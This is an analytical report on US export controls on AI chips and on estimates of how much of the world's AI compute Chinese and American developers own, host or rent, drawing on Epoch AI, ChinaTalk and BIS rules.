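# Export controls and the division of world AI compute between American and Chinese blocs

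## What compute is, and what it means to divide it into blocs

Compute is the computing power of AI chips, which companies use to train AI models, run them for users and test ideas for better ones. Most quantitative models of AI progress take the world's supply of compute as a main input and treat it as a single pool. That was a fair simplification while any company with enough money could buy any chip. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to restrict sales of the strongest AI chips to China. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since widened the controls "in fits and starts", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers now use chips made in China, foreign chips they bought legally, smuggled chips, and American chips they rent in other countries. A model that takes only total world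 compute as its input therefore leaves open whose compute it is.

### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and running one consists almost entirely of multiplying the weights by other numbers and adding up the results. An AI chip does a great many of these calculations at once. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in late 2022, can do about 2,000 trillion operations a second if each number takes up only eight bits (binary digits).

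Developers use this capacity in three ways. Training sets the weights of a new model by passing enormous amounts of text and other data through it, and a large run occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Research experiments are mostly smaller runs that test methods for the next large training run. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and about half for research and training. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

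The split between experiments and inference matters for any comparison between countries. Developers find better methods by running experiments and earn revenue from inference, so two groups with equal compute could advance at different speeds if one has many more customers to serve.

### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ so much in strength that a plain count of them means little. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) applies it to chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. In its data, an old Google chip, the TPU v3, reaches 123 trillion operations per second against the H100's 1,979 trillion, so it counts as 0.06 H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100. Nvidia's B200, from the later Blackwell generation,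 counts as about 2.5, a figure from Epoch AI used in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* That article, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, tries to count every chip within China's reach.

American export rules classify chips by a measure closely related to this unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For the H100, that is 1,979 times 8, or about 16,000.

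Both units measure only arithmetic. Running a model for users, known as inference, also requires reading the model's weights from memory again and again, and slow memory leaves the chip's arithmetic circuits idle. A count in these units can therefore greatly understate how useful a chip is for inference. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after Washington tightened the limits on arithmetic in 2023, and gave it little arithmetic capacity (about 0.15 H100e) but very fast memory. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for inference. The units also leave out networking. The H800, an earlier Nvidia chip for China, had roughly the same arithmetic capacity as the H100 but slower links to neighbouring chips. It still counts as a full H100e, although a training run across thousands of chips depends heavily on those links.

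Software is harder to quantify. Engineers have spent many years tuning AI programs for Nvidia's chips, and ChinaTalk leaves open how well Huawei's chips and software work in practice. Huawei's rated performance is also uncertain. The company has published no 8-bit speed for its main chip, the Ascend 910C, so You and colleagues assume that it is twice the 16-bit speed, which makes the chip worth a little under 0.8 H100e. Because of these distortions, H100e probably understates what China can do with its H20s and overstates what it can do with its Ascends.

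Most sellers also don't publish how many chips they ship. You and colleagues mostly divide revenue by estimated prices. They could check the result for Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped the equivalent of 3 million Blackwell chips outside China through October 2025. Their model gave 2.54 million, about 15% too few. When they revised their assumptions about the margins of Google's supplier and how quickly Google switched from one chip generation to the next, their estimate of Google's chips rose by about 5% and their estimate of its compute by 36%. These are among the best-documented companies in the industry, so a difference of 10 or 20% between two estimates of a country's compute should carry little weight.

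### Stock, flow and the makers of chips

The stock is all the compute in existence at a given date, and the flow is what chipmakers add in a given period. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the compute sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales grow at that rate for long, chips less than a year old make up about 60% of all compute sold to date (1 minus 1/2.5). A country that held 10% of the world's stock and received no new chips would hold about 4% a year later. A restriction on sales can therefore change the balance between countries quickly, even though it removes no installed chips.

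Adding up past chip sales gives only a rough estimate of the compute in use. You et al. think a chip typically lasts three to six years, but they do not subtract chips that have failed or been retired, and some recent chips have not yet been installed in a data centre.

Several companies help make each chip. The designers include Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in the United States and Huawei in China. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, produces the logic die, the part that does the arithmetic. Taiwan's TSMC does this for all the leading American designers, and SMIC is its main Chinese counterpart. Memory makers, mostly South Korean, supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes as stacks of memory that sit beside the logic die and feed it data. A packaging plant then joins the die and the memory into one unit.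 Other firms can also be involved. For example, Google decides the overall design of its chips, and the American company Broadcom works out the physical layout and places the orders with TSMC.

A shortage or ban at any one of these steps holds up the finished chip, and the number of chips sold does not show which step is responsible. The steps can also span both blocs. Until Washington tightened its controls, Huawei relied on logic dies from TSMC and on imported HBM, as You and colleagues note, so many of the chips counted as China's "domestic" compute were made partly in the other bloc's factories.

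### Four ways to assign a chip to a bloc

A chip's bloc can depend on where it is, who owns it, who uses it, and whose permission that use requires.

Location is the easiest criterion to establish, and it gives the local government power, since its police can enter the building and its grid supplies the electricity. But companies often run data centres outside their home country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, separates a government's legal claim over a data centre from actual control, which depends on the government's power to enforce its claim, the company's cooperation and international agreements.

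The company that uses a chip is often not the one that owns it, even within one country. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers only ownership, and most leading developers own few of the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Renting hardly affects a count by country when the owner and renter are both American, but it matters a great deal when a Chinese company rents chips from a non-Chinese owner.

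In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu classify compute by its location, the nationality of the data centre's owner and the nationality of the chip's vendor. The vendor's nationality is a fair stand-in for permission, because American export rules apply largely through American chips. But their scheme doesn't classify compute by its user, so it would miss most of what Chinese developers gain by renting abroad.

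In practice, the answers can diverge widely. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was working with Aolani Cloud to install about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. This was still a plan, with a price above $2.5 billion, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that Aolani would own and run the hardware, that it then had about $100 million of equipment, and that it was not clear who was paying for the rest. Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips* places Aolani in Singapore, while other outlets call it only Southeast Asian. At 2.5 H100e a chip, the cluster would hold about 90,000 H100e.

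| Question | Answer | Bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Where do the chips stand? | Malaysia | neither |
| Who owns them? | Aolani Cloud, apparently of Singapore | neither |
| Who uses them? | ByteDance | China |
| Whose permission does the use require? | The US Commerce Department's, since November 2026 | United States |

Malaysia and Singapore are swing holders, countries outside both blocs whose compute could end up serving either. The 90,000 H100e count toward neither bloc if compute is divided by location or owner, but entirely toward China if it is divided by user. The method matters just as much for China's total compute, because chips that Chinese firms use remotely make up more than a third of ChinaTalk's central estimate, and ChinaTalk calls that part the most uncertain.

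The last row of the table covers remote access, which means using chips in another company's data centre, usually by renting them. American rules long left this uncontrolled. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that a company which only provides computing capacity ships nothing to the user and so needs no licence. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100e, or 300 B200s, and the planned Malaysian cluster would be about 120 times that size. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips that are already installed, if their owner later uses them for this purpose.

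Whether the United States can enforce this is less certain. WilmerHale points out that BIS had backed a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law fell short. American officials also cannot shut down a data centre in Malaysia themselves. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that already serve Chinese firms above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The penalty therefore restricts new purchases but not the use of chips already installed. Because sales are growing so fast, however, a data centre company that can buy no more American chips will soon have an outdated fleet.

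Of the four questions, use affects progress most directly, since a model trains as well on rented chips as on owned ones. A bloc is therefore best understood as the developers of the United States and its partners, or those of China, together with the compute they can use. Permission determines how long a bloc can count on compute outside its territory.

### One pool or two

A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI improves once AI does much of the work of improving AI. The modeller projects the growth of compute, adds an estimate of software progress (better algorithms and training methods, which give more capability from the same chips), and lets the resulting AI systems speed up the research that produces the next ones. Treating the world's compute as one pool is a convenient starting point because chip companies report worldwide revenue but rarely say who ends up using the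 chips, so the world total has the best evidence behind it. The modeller also does not have to predict what governments will do. The assumption causes little error while the leading developers' share of the pool stays steady. Export controls are meant to change the shares, and smuggling and renting partly reverse the change, so a one-pool model can have the right total and still be wrong about how much of it any developer can use.

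The division affects two things in particular. The first is the speed of the frontier, meaning how quickly the best model anywhere improves. If chips that would have gone to China go to American developers instead, the frontier may move faster. It may instead move more slowly if the controls cost American chip companies sales that would have paid for new designs, or if fewer researchers worldwide have the compute to test ideas that everyone could then use.

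The other quantity is the gap between the blocs, which can mean two things. The compute gap is one bloc's compute divided by the other's. The capability gap is the number of months before one bloc's best model matches a level the other has already reached. A compute gap of eight to one could go with a capability gap of two years or of four months, depending on how quickly methods spread between the blocs and how much of its compute each has to reserve for customers.

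## How much compute each bloc has

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 15%. They mostly agree on how many chips there are but differ on which ones to count as Chinese. Some include only the chips that Chinese companies bought legally or that Huawei made. Others add smuggled chips, or the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad. Most of the disagreement disappears when these categories are added one at a time to the same world total for the end of 2025.

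### The world total

The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's 5 million H100e at roughly 25% of the world's compute, which implies 20 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report on smuggling, equates 660,000 H100e with about 3% of the stock, which implies 22 million. Both percentages are rounded, so the two figures are compatible.

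The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, from January 2026, gives a lower number from the same data. Its age may explain most of the difference. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, about a fifth of all compute ever sold was sold in the latest quarter, so a count that stopped one quarter earlier would come to about 16 million.

The total covers dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The data in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others. The missing early years hardly matter, because the last two years of shipments make up most of the stock. The missing manufacturers matter little for the world total but somewhat more for China's, because at least nine smaller companies also sell AI chips there. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for individual chips mostly span a factor of two. Some of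 these errors should cancel out in the sum, but You and colleagues missed Nvidia's own figure by 15%, and an error of that size in the total would be 3 million H100e, more than most estimates of all the AI compute in China.

### From 5% to 15%

Epoch AI's lowest estimate of China's share of the world's compute is "just over 5%", the share that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Each of the five largest American cloud and internet companies owned more. The estimate covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips sold to customers in mainland China. It omits smuggled chips, which Chinese companies also own, because they don't appear in sales data.

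Epoch AI adds up nearly 300,000 H100e of publicly alleged smuggling and calls that a quarter of what China had imported legally or produced itself, which implies a legal and domestic stock of about 1.2 million H100e. ChinaTalk's itemised count is close to this, with about 460,000 H100e of legal imports, nearly half of it H20s, and about 700,000 H100e of Huawei chips. ChinaTalk took most of these numbers from Epoch AI's sales data, so its count only partly confirms the estimate. A stock of 1.2 million is 6% of the world total if that total is 20 million H100e, and a little over 5% if it is 22 million.

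Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e of chips have been smuggled into China, which raises the compute inside the country to about 1.9 million H100e, or 9% of the world total. The estimate combines court cases and press reports with guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected. Counting these chips in China moves them from another country's count but doesn't change the world total, because Nvidia's sales already include them. The 90% interval for smuggling runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so China's share on this definition could be anywhere from 7% to 14%.

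ChinaTalk also includes nine smaller Chinese chipmakers that Epoch AI's sales data omit. The largest are Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, with about 70,000 H100e sold, and Cambricon, with about 44,000. Together, the nine add roughly 200,000 H100e, which brings the total in China to 2.1 million, or 10%.

Epoch AI has since reached about the same share using a different method. It used customs records and estimates of domestic production to work out where chips ended up, and published the results in October 2026 in its AI chip imports explorer, which is listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. It found that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the United States' share at roughly 75%.

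The match at 10% is only approximate, however. The explorer came out ten months after the end of 2025, and how many smuggled chips it captures depends on which country's customs records one trusts. In 2024 and 2025, for example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Chinese companies also rent compute in other countries' data centres. ChinaTalk's median estimate of this is about 1.03 million H100e, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. Adding it brings the Chinese total to 3.1 million H100e, or 15% of the world's compute. ChinaTalk's own total is lower, at 2.8 million, mostly because it uses a lower figure for smuggling (452,000).

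| What counts as China's | H100e, end of 2025 | Share of 20 million | Largest uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.2 million | 6% | Huawei's output and real speed |
| The above plus smuggled chips | 1.9 million | 9% | undetected smuggling |
| The above plus smaller Chinese makers' chips | 2.1 million | 10% | units sold and rated speeds |
| The above plus chips rented abroad | 3.1 million | 15% | size of the rentals |

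The compute gap depends just as much on whether chips are counted by owner or by location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Chinese owners legally held 6%, so the gap is about twelve to one even before counting other American owners. By location, the gap is about seven to one, with 72% of compute in the United States and 10% in China.

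China uses 15% of the world's AI compute. The other 85% includes compute in countries outside both blocs, so the American bloc probably uses five or six times as much as the Chinese bloc. This ratio is the most relevant to AI progress, but it is also the least certain. ChinaTalk's 90% range for all the compute China can use is 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e. The rest of the world has about ten times China's compute at the bottom of that range and about three times at the top.

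### Counting from the demand side

ChinaTalk published a second estimate, based on the computing needs of Chinese AI services. It estimates that chatbots, business customers, recommendation systems, surveillance and other services use about 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Chips that serve users sit idle at night, and operators need spare capacity for busy hours, so ChinaTalk assumes 55% utilization and arrives at 431,000 H100e installed.

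For training, it starts from the 2.8 million chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, raises this by half to allow for suspected underreporting by Chinese companies, and scales it up to cover the country's other developers. The result is 298 million H100e-hours a year, which would require about 128,000 H100e if training chips run for four months a year at 80% of capacity. The two estimates total around 558,000 H100e.

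That is the minimum needed to do the work. To estimate China's total from this, ChinaTalk assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has ever bought are in use at a given moment, because many are still in transit, being installed or held in reserve. This gives 2.8 million, almost exactly the supply-side number, which another ChinaTalk author had worked out separately.

I would not read much into the similar results of the two methods. The 20% comes from conversations and common guesses, and using 10% instead gives 5.6 million chips, while 30% gives 1.9 million. The method also seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that sit idle overnight or between training runs, while the 20% is defined as the share of chips at work. On average over the year, about 270,000 chips are at work, and dividing that by 20% gives only 1.4 million. The two methods also cover different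 chips, since the supply-side total includes rented chips but the 20% refers to chips China has purchased.

A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's first article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second) at the end of 2025. The comment does not give the number format. At 16 bits, the figure would be about 1.6 million H100e, a little below the count of chips inside China. At 8 bits, it would be half that. The figure is weak evidence until someone checks what the speech measured, but it makes a domestic stock of 4 or 5 million look less likely.

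### Is China's share rising or falling?

China's share depends on whether its supply keeps pace with world sales of AI compute. Those sales grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. The world's stock of AI compute has grown at a similar pace. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* listed a 2.6-fold rise in capacity over a year.

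Assuming 2.5-fold annual growth, the world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 were about 8 million a year earlier. China's legally acquired and Huawei-made compute was 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, and an estimated 0.53 million of that came from Ascends that Huawei added during the year, according to You and colleagues. It was therefore at most 0.67 million at the end of 2024, so its share of the world total fell from at most 8% to about 6%. The true fall was somewhat smaller, because some of the H20s also arrived in early 2025. Epoch AI also finds that China's owned share has decreased over time.

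Smuggling made up for much of this. Epoch AI estimates that it brought in about 160,000 H100e in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. With smuggled chips included, China's share was about 10% at the end of 2024 and 9% a year later, but these estimates are far too uncertain to show that the share fell.

The world probably added about 30 million H100e in 2026. Google alone received 2 million in the third quarter, as much as all the compute in China at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, which would be under 1.2 million H100e even if Nvidia had made all 30 million. If China had received only Huawei's chips, the share of world compute located in China would have dropped from 9% to 6% or less.

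Epoch AI's import data don't clearly show a drop that large, since they still put China at about 10% in October. Either legal imports and smuggling made up much of the shortfall, or the two methods differ by a few points. I lean towards thinking that the share of compute located in China is falling, but my confidence is low.

The trend in the compute each bloc uses is even harder to establish, because ChinaTalk's figure for rented compute covers only one point in time. Plans for large clusters, such as ByteDance's in Malaysia, suggest that rentals were growing until the American licence rule of November 2026. If so, the share of the world's compute that Chinese developers could use may have held steady or risen while the share they owned fell.

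Counting in H100e may also understate the change. Epoch AI found that capacity for agentic inference, which runs AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in the year that ordinary compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Its index for agentic inference accounts for memory and the links between chips. The difference presumably came from newer chips, most of which China can get only by smuggling or renting.

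### Why older counts gave China more

Before anyone had good data on chip sales, researchers added up the capacity of known AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) did this and found that about 75% of the capacity was in the United States and 15% in China. The American share is close to the customs-based estimate, but the Chinese share is 1.5 times as large as its customs-based estimate.

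Lists like this include only the clusters that researchers have heard of. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, which uses Epoch AI's cluster data, estimates that the data cover 10 to 20% of world capacity and treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound. The American figures have larger gaps, so the missing Chinese clusters don't make China's share too low.

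At the end of 2024, the list contained Chinese clusters totalling about 350,000 H100e, or roughly 40% of what the chip counts imply for China. The American clusters came to about 930,000 H100e, or about 16% of what the United States had if it held 72% of the world's stock. A likely reason the list covers a smaller share of American compute is that companies such as Google spread much of theirs over many ordinary data centres, which nobody announces as supercomputers.

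The coverage also makes these lists unreliable for tracking trends. In the Federal Reserve's figures, China was ahead of the United States in mid-2021, with 42% of the listed capacity. Its share fell to 14% by the end of 2023, rose to 23% a year later and stood at 18% in July 2025. China's listed capacity doubled within one month in March 2024, and the table has no Chinese value for the first half of 2025. Some of the decline since 2021 is surely real, since American companies bought very large numbers of H100s in 2023 and 2024, but the later swings probably reflect what became public more than what China built.

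### The largest single sites

The size of a country's largest data centres matters as well as its total compute, because a big training run is easiest with many chips in one place. The gap between the largest American and Chinese data centres is wider than the gap in any of the usual national totals. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 81,000 H100e in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the world's largest data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, had about 1.11 million. Horinger had about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

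The ratio changes quickly. By the end of November, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100e, which would lower Horinger to 5.5% of its capacity. Another building at Horinger was due to open in December and would bring the ratio back to 7%. Even the fifth-largest American site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Atlanta, has 769,000 H100e, more than nine times as much as Horinger.

Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger campus than Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, with about 123,000 H100e, or 8% of Colossus 2's capacity in November. The data centre company VNET runs the campus, and ByteDance may use it.

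The Chinese sites also need far more electricity and money for the same compute. Horinger gets about 480 H100e per megawatt of computing equipment power, compared with almost 1,200 at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's estimates imply a cost of about $79,000 per H100e at Horinger and $32,000 at Colossus 2. Horinger therefore has 18% as many megawatts as Colossus 2 but a much smaller share of its compute.

These figures are rough estimates. Epoch AI uses satellite images to estimate when a building was finished and how much cooling it has, then infers which chips are inside from what Huawei had available. For Horinger, it also assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, the reported rate for the surrounding development zone. Epoch AI warns that its coverage is incomplete, especially for sites below 100 megawatts, and it may have missed a large Chinese site.

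The available data suggest that China's largest site, the VNET campus, is falling further behind. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The VNET campus reached 123,000 H100e in December 2025, a little over a year after Colossus 1, the predecessor of Colossus 2, had 100,000. Epoch AI projects that the campus will reach 388,000 in September 2027, about two years after the largest American site passed that level.

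## Which chips the United States lets China buy, and which China accepts

Chinese developers had access to about 3.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which legal imports of American chips supplied about 460,000. An American company needs a BIS licence to sell a strong AI chip to China, and the Chinese buyer needs Beijing's consent to import it. Washington was the main obstacle for the first three years of the controls. Since August 2025 Beijing has also turned American chips away, and in 2026 BIS approved far more of them than China let in.

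### How BIS judges a chip

BIS looks first at a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second times bits per operation, in whichever number format gives the highest result. The H100's TPP is 15,832. Its successor, the H200, has faster memory but the same arithmetic speed, so its TPP is the same. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368. Nvidia designed the B300, the strongest chip of its Blackwell generation, for 4-bit arithmetic. It performs up to about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 60,000.

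Under the thresholds that BIS adopted in October 2023, any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. Buyers could easily get around this limit alone by wiring together many small chips below the threshold, so BIS also calculates performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of only 1,600 still needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or higher. A chip with 4,800 TPP and about 810 square millimetres of silicon, close to the largest die a factory can print, has that density, so the test catches small chips that do as much arithmetic per square millimetre as a large restricted one.

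Exporters must also notify BIS before shipping chips that fall just below these limits. This rule covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's H20 uses the H100's 814-square-millimetre die with most of its arithmetic capacity switched off, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. It fell short of the first TPP threshold by 32 points and the second density threshold by 0.3, so until April 2025 Nvidia could sell it to China without notifying BIS or getting a licence.

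| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | TPP | TPP per mm² | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Sale to China, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 (8-bit) | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | needs a licence, because of its bandwidth |
| H100 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 15,832 | 19 | 3,350 | case-by-case review |
| H200 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 15,832 | 19 | 4,800 | case-by-case review |
| B300 | about 15,000 (4-bit) | about 60,000 | about 37 | 8,000 | presumption of denial |

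A company that needs a licence may still get one. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses an application unless the applicant shows why its case is an exception. Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs each application with no default answer. Companies seldom apply when they expect a refusal, so BIS expected about 100 more applications a year when it moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

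### From the H800 to the H20

The rule of October 2022 required a licence only if a chip had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that ran at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded by cutting the H100's link speed from 900 gigabytes a second to 400 and selling the slower chip to China as the H800. The H800 and the earlier A800 presumably account for most of the roughly 240,000 H100e that China imported legally in chips other than the H20. The rule made large training runs in China less efficient, but for a year it did little to reduce the total processing power China could buy.

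BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by replacing the link-speed test with one based on performance density, which made the H800 subject to the same licence requirement as the H100. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS also extended the requirement to companies anywhere with headquarters or a parent in an arms-embargoed country, so a Chinese company could no longer avoid it by ordering through a foreign subsidiary.

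After that, China's legal supply consisted mostly of H20s. ChinaTalk counted about 220,000 H100e of them, or about 1.5 million physical chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House of Representatives' panel on China, wrote in a letter that the H20 was far better than anything Huawei could produce, especially in memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. He wanted BIS to stop comparing export chips with the best American ones and to set the limit just above what China could mass-produce itself.

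By then the government had already tried to bring fast memory under the controls. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, and any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth, needed a licence for China. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on unsold stock and purchase commitments, Liu (2025) reported in *Nvidia takes $5.5 billion hit as US clamps down*. China had accounted for 13% of Nvidia's sales the year before. According to TechRepublic's *US Blocks NVIDIA Chip Sales to China*, China's share had been 26% in 2022, before the first controls.

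The administration reversed the ban after about three months, in July 2025, and allowed limited sales in return for 15% of the revenue (Alleyne 2025, *Trump Says the US Will 'Referee' Nvidia's Chip Talks with China*). Nvidia promised Chinese customers about 700,000 more H20s, or a little over 100,000 H100e. Then Beijing told Chinese companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, citing security concerns, and Nvidia ended production. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that finished dies were left unused at the American packaging company Amkor.

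### The H200 rule

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would collect 25% of the price. The H200 has nearly seven times the arithmetic throughput of the H20. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, had argued that Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei would have less reason to catch up if China could buy American chips. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump's green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025) also quotes Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, who called the hope of keeping China dependent "a delusion" because China would build its own industry regardless. Sacks's argument holds only if China buys enough American chips to displace domestic ones.

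The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026, moving chips to case-by-case review if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well inside both limits. AMD's MI325X, which BIS also names as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the TPP limit just above it. The B300 exceeds both limits.

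The exporter has to meet several conditions:

- Its total sales of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what it has sold to customers in the United States.
- The exports may not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips, or divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States has to test a sample of every shipment there.
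- The chips may not go to military users, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses them remotely.

The 50% cap is looser than it sounds. BIS measures it in cumulative TPP since the product first went on sale, so Nvidia can count every H200 it has sold in the United States, including those sold before China was allowed to buy any. The cap also applies to each product separately, so a second eligible chip would have its own allowance, and the rule sets no ceiling on China's total imports.

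The condition on foundry capacity could be much stricter, depending on how BIS interprets it. TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips on closely related processes. In December 2025 Nvidia told Chinese customers that it would add production capacity for the H200, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Under the rule, Nvidia would have to certify that this capacity would not otherwise have made chips for American customers, which is hard to argue while Blackwell chips are scarce. It would not have this problem when selling existing stock.

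The 25% charge is separate from the licence rule, but the testing requirement lets the government collect it, because the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, have to pass through the United States on their way to China. *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю*, a retelling of a Reuters report by the Ukrainian outlet izvestia.kiev.ua, describes the charge as a duty on importing the chips into the United States. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the chips take this route.

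The rule also treats Chinese companies differently depending on where they want the chips. BIS can review a ByteDance application for H200s in China on its merits, but it presumes denial if the company wants to install them in its own data centre in Malaysia.

### What Beijing allows

Chinese officials held emergency meetings after Trump's announcement in December 2025. Reuters reported that one proposal would have required companies to buy a set ratio of domestic chips with every H200. Press reports from November 2025 say that regulators had already told state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips, and told projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them.

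For private companies, Beijing settled on small quotas. The Information reported in July 2026 that Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but that officials wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites this report and adds that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s by November. This division makes sense for Beijing because Nvidia's chips and software have their largest advantage in training, while inference gives Huawei and other domestic makers a large market with less demanding requirements.

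Chinese companies want many more H200s. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China at the end of October, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Chinese approval. Buyers would not pay such high prices if they could import those chips freely. The price is the best evidence that Beijing's import policy, not a lack of demand, was holding back legal sales in 2026.

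The policy has also reduced the share of foreign chips. The research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers to provide 21% of China's AI server market in 2026, down from 34% in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). So far this supports Baker more than Sacks, because the foreign share is falling even though Washington offered a much better chip than the H20.

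Beijing has been more relaxed about one weaker product, the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card that Nvidia released in September 2026 and can ship to China without a licence. NDTV Profit's *China May Let Alibaba Buy Nvidia's RTX Chips, Information Says* cites a report by The Information that China's industry ministry told some companies it intended to approve their purchases. The companies want the cards mainly for inference, which Beijing had wanted to reserve for domestic chips, so Beijing's policy may depend as much on companies' chip shortages as on any fixed principle.

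### What was delivered

BIS approved 879,000 H200s and MI325Xs for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published these figures on 19 November. Tencent received approval for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. In Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether the Commerce Department had done a serious security review.

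An H200 counts as one H100e, so full delivery would have added about 0.9 million H100e to the 2.1 million inside China at the end of 2025. The 50% cap would have allowed full delivery only if American customers had bought at least 1.76 million of the two chips.

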